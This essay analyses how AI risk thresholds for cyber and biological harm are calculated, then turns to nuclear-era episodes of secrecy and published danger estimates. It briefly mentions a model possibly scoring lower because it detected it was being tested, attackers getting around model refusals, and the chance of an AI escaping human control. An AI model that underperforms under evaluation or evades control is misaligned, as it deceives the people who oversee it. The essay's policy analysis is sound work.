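The calculation multiplies the added harm by a number for how easily attackers can access the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. Releasing the model's weights counts as 2, because anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Access for vetted customers counts as between 0.001 and 0.09, depending on the attacker, since a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than an amateur can. The added harm then totals $136 billion for released weights and $0.3 billion for vetted access.

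Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as their reference limit. To keep the added harm below it, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.015

The 1.5% figure is less precise than it looks. Anterola and colleagues say that all the inputs except the overall baseline and the test results are their own informed guesses, made before any proper elicitation. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to the $500 billion baseline, and they cite no source for the access multipliers. The permitted access rises from 1.5% to about 7% if the baseline is $100 billion, and falls to about 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

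They are most confident that public access would exceed the limit, a conclusion that holds across the whole range of baselines. With the central baseline, the estimate of added harm would have to be 68 times too high for the conclusion to fail. That margin is wide, but the limit of $1 billion a year is only 0.2% of the assumed baseline, which researchers know only to within a factor of ten. Statistics on global cybercrime would therefore not reveal an increase of that size.

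The calculation also omits some effects that would raise the total and others that would lower it, such as AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the total would fall to about $31 billion if AI-assisted defence prevented 75% of the added harm from phishing, fraud and attacks on smaller companies.

On the other hand, they apply the model's higher success rates only to the extra attempts, although existing attackers would presumably use the model too. If the success rate for the original 50,000 ransomware attempts rose from 50% to 60%, those attempts would cause another $20 billion of harm. Applying the higher success rates to the original attempts for every type of attack in the first three rows of the table would raise the total from $68 billion to about $164 billion.

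### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion limit comes from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total. They acknowledge the mismatch and describe the limit as a rough reference, but their comparison doesn't show whether any single incident would reach it.

Most of the added harm comes from attacks that are far from catastrophic. The inputs imply about 1.9 million extra successful phishing attacks a year, at $10,000 each. Only the two types of attack in the last row have an average cost above $1 billion, and the inputs imply that AI would add one successful attack of either type about every 380 years. Some attacks in the row above, where average costs reach $500 million, would also cost more than $1 billion, but the figures aren't enough to work out how many.

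A government could reasonably want to limit a slow loss of $68 billion a year, but that would be a limit on ordinary crime, and it could lead to very different safeguards from a limit on disasters. A developer trying to prevent fraud should concentrate on the huge number of unskilled users, while one trying to prevent an attack on a power grid should worry more about a few capable groups that can get past its checks.

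To set a threshold for catastrophic harm, researchers would need to estimate how often losses exceed a given amount. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare attacks cause most of the damage, because it relies on experts' estimates of averages. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

### A threshold at the first complete attack

Anterola and colleagues propose several cyber thresholds of increasing severity. The lowest would require stronger safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Researchers, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, have tested successive models on this simulation.

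| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

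OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while the AI Security Institute reports 3 of 10. The two figures probably describe different sets of runs. With so few runs, they are hard to tell apart, since 2 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%, and 3 of 10 with a rate from 7% to 65%. The institute's count for Mythos Preview rose from 3 of 10 in April to 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

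This threshold is practical because outsiders with access to the simulation can test for it, and it doesn't depend on a disputed estimate of the cost of cybercrime. The fixed budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A model that never finishes within the budget might therefore still finish for a well-funded criminal group that uses more tokens.

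Anterola and colleagues want to avoid a situation in which a single chance result decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. They therefore count it as crossed only when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. This interval is a standard way of finding the success rates that are compatible with a count such as 2 of 10. But the lower end is above zero whenever there has been at least one success. For one success in n runs, the lower end of a 95% interval is:

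1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With ten runs this is about 0.25%, and it stays positive for any number of runs. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one complete attack", so one lucky run is enough to cross the threshold. That may be acceptable, since a single success proves that the model can complete the attack, but it doesn't show that the model can do so often enough to be useful to criminals.

The number of runs also affects the result. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and about a 63% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number in advance, which prevents a developer from ending the test when the results suit it, but someone still has to choose the number.

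A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed, say, 5%. A model would then need to complete the attack in at least three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 would fall below the threshold on OpenAI's count and above it on the institute's. This example shows why Anterola and colleagues might want to avoid having to defend a figure such as 5%, which is partly why they chose zero.

A result of zero also doesn't establish that a model's true success rate is low. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for the models that completed none of their ten or fifteen runs, but zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten runs about a third of the time.

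The larger problem is that the threshold doesn't come from the harm calculation. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this. They set the threshold where models go from completing no simulated attacks to completing some, and would keep it there even if the dollar figures changed. Those figures imply a much lower threshold. With public access, a model that completed no simulated attacks but helped with phishing and fraud as much as Mythos Preview would add about $50 billion a year in harm, which is 50 times the reference limit.

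The calculation also depends heavily on how researchers estimate the success rate against large organisations. The $67.9 billion figure uses the 60% success rate from the simulation. Anterola and colleagues also calculate the rate by multiplying estimates for the separate steps, taken from the ransomware scenario in Murray and colleagues, and get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They don't resolve the difference. The simulation is easier than a real attack in at least one respect, because it gives every model the same fixed way into the network. But the step estimates describe a different kind of attack, so neither figure is clearly right.

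### A threshold for AI research

The exact calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is for the automation of AI research, and it is possible because it does not include harm. Anterola and colleagues propose that a company has crossed the threshold if its models improve at least five times faster than their earlier trend for at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

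On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 134 days earlier, scored 145. Anthropic's models were therefore improving at about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 points a year in the earlier trend. The rate of improvement had increased by a factor of about 2.7, well below five.

Anterola and colleagues chose the factor of five to reconcile the companies' existing thresholds. Progress at five times the usual rate for three months adds as much extra progress as double the usual rate for a year, which is roughly how they interpret OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. This is useful for comparing companies. But nobody has estimated how much more likely a catastrophe becomes at five times the usual rate, so calculating whether a company has crossed the threshold doesn't establish that the threshold is set at the right level.

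### Why biology has no figure

For biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't produce a number. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare their assumptions with records of breaches and ransom payments. But sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to leave a useful record of how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm, so experts can refine their guesses but can't check them against data.

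Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated network attack. A suitable test would cover the whole process, remain difficult for the best models and give results that independent groups have confirmed. Some tests of written knowledge are already too easy. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them.

The results of those trials are also hard to interpret. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have performed worse because it detected that it was being tested.

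Some stages of a biological attack depend on physical materials and hands-on skill, so high scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence about the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues do not yet have expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, and the practical stages matter most.

They describe how a threshold might work once those estimates exist. A computer would combine them into a range for the total uplift, and safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of that range exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a factor of 2. If the central estimate were 1.3 but the 90th percentile were 2.4, the model would cross the threshold even though it probably helps attackers by much less than a factor of 2.

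The biological threshold uses the upper end of the uncertainty range, while the cyber threshold uses the lower end. Under the biological rule, a developer that knows little about its model's effects is more likely to face restrictions, so it has a reason to pay for better studies. Applied to cyber, the same rule would have put some models over the threshold before they completed an attack, because none of the zero results in the table rules out a substantial success rate.

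### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to skip the separate stages and ask people to estimate the total risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people.

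The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In a summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute says the forecasts were for 2028 and calls the study the largest ever of expert views on how AI might enable the use of bioweapons.

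Taken at face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points equals at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A government that would accept at most 0.5 percentage points of added risk could conclude that these abilities together add too much. But it could not tell which ability was responsible. Nor could it tell whether a slightly weaker model would be acceptable, because the forecasts cover only two levels of capability and the threshold lies somewhere between them.

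The increase may also reflect more than AI models' effect on attackers. Experts who imagine AI matching top virologists may also imagine other advances in biotechnology that would make an epidemic more likely. The institute asked separately how various safeguards would change the risk.

No one could tell from the historical record, within any useful time, whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years would be 86% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and still 47% if it were 1.5%.

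Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) converts possible trial results into changes in risk. According to Murray and colleagues, it considers questions such as how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Researchers can measure part of the answer with harmless laboratory work.

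### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Active Site published a randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Among those with access, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

The group with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical single task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

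That uncertainty grows quickly when several tasks follow one another. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of five stages by 1.4, it would multiply the overall chance by about 5. A multiplier of 0.74 at each stage would cut the overall chance by almost 80%, and one of 2.62 could in principle raise it more than 120-fold. The direct count of people who finished shows no sign of a fivefold increase, but four or five successes in each group are too few to rule one out with much confidence.

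The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the trial's results and then to reconsider their forecasts of an epidemic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They thought the likelihood of such an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

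The experts' worse performance is awkward because the 1.5% from the earlier study is the median expert's forecast, and Anterola and colleagues plan to rely on experts for the missing estimates. Predicting the outcome of one trial differs from predicting an epidemic, but few other relevant predictions can be checked.

The participants' forecasts also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers. The trial may have given them useful evidence, or they may have copied one another. In either case, people who expect a fivefold uplift to double the risk are assuming that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an attack.

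The trial is weak evidence about current models, which are more capable than those of mid-2025, but it shows that a model's score on a virology test is a poor substitute for watching people use the model. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models score about 52% on one such test, compared with about 22% for human experts. Basing a threshold on that score alone would have meant assuming that a model with expert-level knowledge gives novices expert-level skill.

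### Data that would narrow the estimates

For cyberattacks, data on how well developers control access to their models would be most useful. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, vetted access adds about $0.3 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime and falls below the limit, but only because of multipliers they chose themselves. Auditors could measure how often criminals pass identity checks, take over customers' accounts or get around a model's refusals. Better figures for the total cost would matter less to this decision, since public access exceeds the limit with any baseline they consider.

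Records of failed attacks would also help. Researchers need both failures and successes to estimate a success rate, but attackers and victims mostly reveal the successes. Data on insurance claims and ransom payments could replace some of the assumed losses. Having a human panel estimate the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts would show whether the simulated estimates are as low as the ransomware comparison suggests.

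Researchers can also test their methods by predicting results. Murray and colleagues hope to do this for trials that compare hackers with and without AI. One of their calculations already implies that once models can solve all of BountyBench, there will be a large increase in ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. Security companies should be able to detect such an increase, but explaining its cause would be harder because models, defences and criminal tactics all change at once.

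In biology, a larger trial would help. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That's roughly four times as many people as Active Site recruited, and the trial would need to finish before the AI models it tested were out of date. Researchers could also use harmless materials to test single stages. More people succeed at these, so a smaller trial can give a clear answer. For the stages that trials can't cover, a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, with SaferAI in charge of risk modelling, is working on a standard way to collect expert estimates.

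Even a very large trial would narrow only the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed. Expected harm also rises in direct proportion to the number of people who will try, which the trial would not measure.

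## What nuclear weapons research withheld and what it published

Nuclear physicists could measure many of the quantities that determined how dangerous their work was, which nobody can yet do for AI-assisted biological attacks. Even so, they disagreed about what to publish. From 1939, scientists and governments hid some of their estimates of danger and released others, and much of what followed is now known.

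### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

A critical mass is the smallest amount of nuclear material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons split nuclei, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. To estimate the critical mass of uranium, physicists first had to find out how many neutrons each split nucleus released.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *New report* (2015), from the AI risk institute MIRI, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work,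 and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

The discovery in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium made the danger much more plausible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, reports that when Szilard raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

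In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes asking that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. He also promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own uranium work but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

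Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. They had sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later they agreed to delay publication. Szilard's friends now cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he wanted to publish.

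The French group believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American press release had wrongly suggested that the key result was already public. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth instead blames a letter in *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

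Szilard's plan needed everyone to cooperate. If six laboratories each had a 90% chance of complying, there would be only a 53% chance that all of them would. This is the unilateralist's curse, made worse because a laboratory that expects someone else to publish has a reason to publish first. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

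On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and started experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the war office. Szilard had tried to keep such results secret, and Weart calls his failure disastrous, but publication alerted Britain as well as Germany.

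### The secrets of 1940

Physicists became more willing to keep secrets once the war began. In February 1940 Szilard completed a paper on how a nuclear reactor might work and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis and a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a paper that described the first steps towards making plutonium. But this secrecy relied on each scientist recognising the hazard, and in June two physicists at Berkeley published an essential part of the same process because they had not noticed its connection to bombs.

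The US government did nothing to close it. When Szilard asked its uranium committee for help in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send uranium papers to a committee before printing them. This committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the public spirit of their authors. Within a few weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research.

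That spring Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, made the most consequential estimate of critical mass. Others had imagined that a bomb would contain tons of natural uranium, which helps explain why the French thought a bomb was so remote. Frisch and Peierls concluded that it was possible to isolate enough uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, for an explosive critical mass. They reported this in a memorandum to the British government and did not publish it. Weart traces the Hiroshima bomb to this result.

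The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is the best historical case for calculating a danger level and restricting the result. Its main content was an idea hazard, because a government that learned a practical bomb was possible could have its own physicists work out the details. Restricting the memorandum did little to delay the British response, because only a government could build a bomb or prepare for one, and the British government already had the memorandum. Few AI threats are like this, least of all in cybersecurity, where many organisations have to respond.

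Supporters of secrecy often cite another result from 1940. Reactors use a material called a moderator to slow neutrons down, and carbon, as graphite, works only if it absorbs very few of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it was extremely small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

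Weart is right to say only that publishing the figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The Germans would probably have noticed their mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure, so secrecy may well have kept them from building a working reactor. Its effect on their bomb program is much less clear. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says that by 1942 Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb, largely for logistical reasons. Those reasons would have remained even with the right moderator.

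Secrecy also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. They too could have corrected their view if they had seen Anderson and Fermi's figure.

OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused. MIRI gives Szilard more credit because he kept many sensitive results out of print and seems to have encouraged others to do the same. Both judgments can be right, since the campaign failed in 1939 and a similar one succeeded in 1940, when France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the censorship six months earlier.

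### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

By 1942, physicists planning the American bomb had considered that it might set off a reaction far more destructive than the explosion itself. In a later account summarised by Nautilus, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled J. Robert Oppenheimer telling him that the heat of a bomb might cause light atoms to fuse, as they do in the sun, and that the reaction might spread through the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. Several scientists checked and concluded that this could not happen.

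In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument about the atmosphere in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared how quickly hot air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei with how quickly it would lose energy as radiation. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

The physicists tried to exaggerate the danger wherever they were uncertain. For instance, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the most extreme temperatures, around 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains, which they found disquieting. But they calculated that no bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air to such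 temperatures.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended LA-602 less confidently, allowing for a remote chance that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. They called more work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. Los Alamos later released the report to the public.

Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, had already published a different version of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* five months before LA-602 (Bethe, 1946). He explained that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million and still takes billions of years to consume the star's hydrogen. In the open, radiation would also quickly carry heat away from the small region around a bomb. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins",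 and that scientists should re-examine the question before testing any improved bomb. According to Time, he also told a Senate committee that ignition seemed extremely unlikely.

Bethe's article shows that scientists can publish an argument for safety without publishing how to build the weapon. But its readers would not have learned that the safety margin was much thinner at extreme temperatures, or that three of Bethe's colleagues wanted better experiments. A company that publishes a safety case's conclusion but keeps the derivation private leaves its readers in a similar position.

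### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number from this episode comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the earth above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton had set a risk threshold on behalf of everyone alive. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

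Neither LA-602 nor Bethe's article contains such a probability. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. Without a published derivation, readers could not tell which version was right, or whether anyone had calculated either.

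*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it* (2025) repeats the figure of one in three million and reports that Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Bethe could rely on well-tested theories of how nuclei behave, but no comparable theory predicts whether an AI system will escape control. If a company published only the final probability, outsiders would find it as hard to check as Compton's.

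Outside reviewers would probably not have changed the physicists' answer, since later work confirmed it. But they could have examined the chance that the argument was wrong. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in the calculation, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if there was one. The risk of ignition from such a mistake would have been 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's reported limit, even if the calculated chance of ignition was zero. A second team that had not seen the first team's work might have reduced that risk, and the project could have set one up without telling the public.

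Outsiders also have different reasons for asking questions. In March 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist from outside the nuclear field, wrote to Bethe about the coming underwater tests. He thought an outsider would find the argument for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe very weak. He also feared the public would turn against science if it later learned the evidence for safety had been flimsy.

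Even Dudley's mistaken challenge led to better evidence. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory first answered him in a classified letter to the Department of Energy. In 1979, two Livermore scientists published a fuller analysis, apparently prompted by the dispute. They calculated that a reaction could spread through the oceans only if they contained about 20 times as much deuterium as they do and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. This is also a published danger level, but it doesn't help an attacker because nobody could reach it.

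### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the government considered the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine had commissioned the article from Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts a broad category of information about nuclear weapons. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) explained the government's theory to lawyers at the time. Under this theory, also known as "born secret", information that met the law's definition was secret from the moment someone thought of it, so the government did not need to show that an official had classified it or that anyone had leaked it.

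*The H-Bomb Case* reports that *The Progressive* rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and later that month he replaced this order with a preliminary injunction. The government argued that the article would help other countries develop a hydrogen bomb, according to the contemporary report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. The magazine argued that publication would not cause the immediate, direct and irreparable harm that could justify restricting the press.

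The lawsuit drew other people's attention to the secret. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009) describes a letter in which physicists at Argonne National Laboratory told a senator which published sources revealed it. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. The *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed Hansen's letter in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*.

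The government gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. It had kept the article out of print for just over six months. An appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November.

Parker says the government made its decision because the secret was out. Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, emphasises that none of the articles had enough technical detail to design a weapon, and that the government wanted to avoid a huge and probably unpopular legal fight with the press. Both explanations are plausible. The case ended before the courts settled whether the government may suppress an idea that a private citizen has worked out from public sources. The case also provides no evidence about whether the article helped any country build a bomb.

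Anterola and colleagues worked largely from public data and their own guesses. A company would likewise gain little by keeping the derivation of an AI threshold secret if outsiders already had the materials to reproduce it. A public attempt to stop such a calculation might even attract more readers to it. Secrecy is more promising when the derivation depends on private test results, because outsiders cannot reconstruct those from published sources.

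### How many warheads would cause a nuclear winter?

As soon as the Second World War ended, weapons scientists estimated how many bombs would endanger humanity. A secret Los Alamos estimate from 1945 was 10 to 100 "superbombs", according to Gizmodo's *In 1945, Scientists Calculated How Many Nukes Could Destroy The World*. Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take* explains that the scientists were mainly concerned about radioactive contamination of the air. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many ordinary atomic bombs would contaminate the atmosphere, but reviewers did not mark it unclassified until 2024.

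It is hard to see how keeping these documents secret for so long protected security. Knowing how many bombs would poison the whole atmosphere doesn't help anyone build one, and a government that already had them would have learned that using too many would harm its own people. The number could also have helped the public decide how large an arsenal to accept.

A group of civilian scientists published a similar kind of estimate. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) adapted methods for studying volcanic eruptions to model the dust and smoke from a nuclear war. They found that the smoke could block sunlight and cause months of freezing temperatures, and that even a 100-megaton exchange, equivalent to 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons each, could severely affect the climate. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, they acknowledged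 their model's limitations.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, a member of the group, based a policy proposal on this. Sagan (1983) begins *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* by accepting that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), he called for rapid cuts to fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide, a threshold below which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely.

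Because Sagan published a specific number, critics could question how much smoke the fires would produce and how long it would remain in the air. In 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued for a milder effect in the same journal that had published Sagan's article. Later estimates were more pessimistic. Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* states that modern climate models show the 1980s predictions were, if anything, too low, and that even small arsenals threaten people far from the fighting. Toon and Turco co-wrote it, so it does not independently confirm their earlier work.

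If the later estimates are right, fewer than 1,000 weapons was not a safe level. A government that had reduced its arsenal to meet Sagan's threshold might have stopped too early, although it would still have been much safer than before. The public could learn of the revisions because Sagan had published the first estimate and others could compare it with new models.

Government scientists were studying the same question in private. A National Security Archive text reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024) describes an internal Livermore study, only recently released, which found that a full-scale war could reduce sunlight at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the land by up to 30°C. Portside, which carried the same text, adds that the Livermore scientists wrote of "cooling" rather than freezing and emphasised the uncertainties. Had the government released the study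 at the time, the public would have had a second opinion from scientists whom few would have suspected of campaigning for disarmament.

Sagan's critics, including the magazine Reason, complained that groups in favour of unilateral disarmament had predictably taken up the idea of nuclear winter. Others saw a lesson for military planners, since a country that launched a successful first strike might still destroy itself through the effects on the climate.

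It is difficult to say how much the threshold influenced governments. According to Physics Today, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev recognised the environmental danger and negotiated treaties to reduce their arsenals from their 1986 peak. But they had many other reasons to negotiate, and later agreements did not follow Sagan's number. A 2002 treaty limited the US and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each, so together they could still deploy at least three times as many as he had recommended for the whole world.

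### An official threshold for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors need to know how much missing material should cause alarm, so the agency publishes a "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A significant quantity differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses during manufacture.

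IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity in time for other countries to respond. Keeping this quantity secret would not work well, because governments must agree to the inspections, plant operators must keep records to the necessary standard, and critics must be able to judge whether the agency is succeeding. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency needs clear and transparent standards so that critics can make that judgment.

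Critics have argued that the published figures are too high. In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to the head of the agency that a bomb required much less material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the group's view that the figures are not technically defensible and that the agency should reduce them by a factor of about eight. The agency's 2022 glossary still lists 8 and 25 kilograms.

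A lower threshold would be much harder to enforce. Suppose a plant handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 0.5%, or 25 kilograms. That uncertainty is about three times the present threshold, so inspectors relying on measurements alone could miss the loss of one significant quantity. If the agency cut the threshold to an eighth of its present level, the uncertainty would be 25 times the threshold. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion* reports that the agency's detection goals had not changed in about fifteen years, though the agency no longer applied them everywhere.

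Publication has allowed people to criticise the threshold for decades, but it has not made the agency change it. Even when critics prove a number wrong, the cost of replacing it can keep it in use. AI developers would be similarly tempted to choose a threshold their tests can detect over one that matches the danger. Anterola and colleagues did something like this openly when they set their cyber threshold at the first complete simulated attack, far above the level their own harm estimates implied.

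### Kilograms and capabilities

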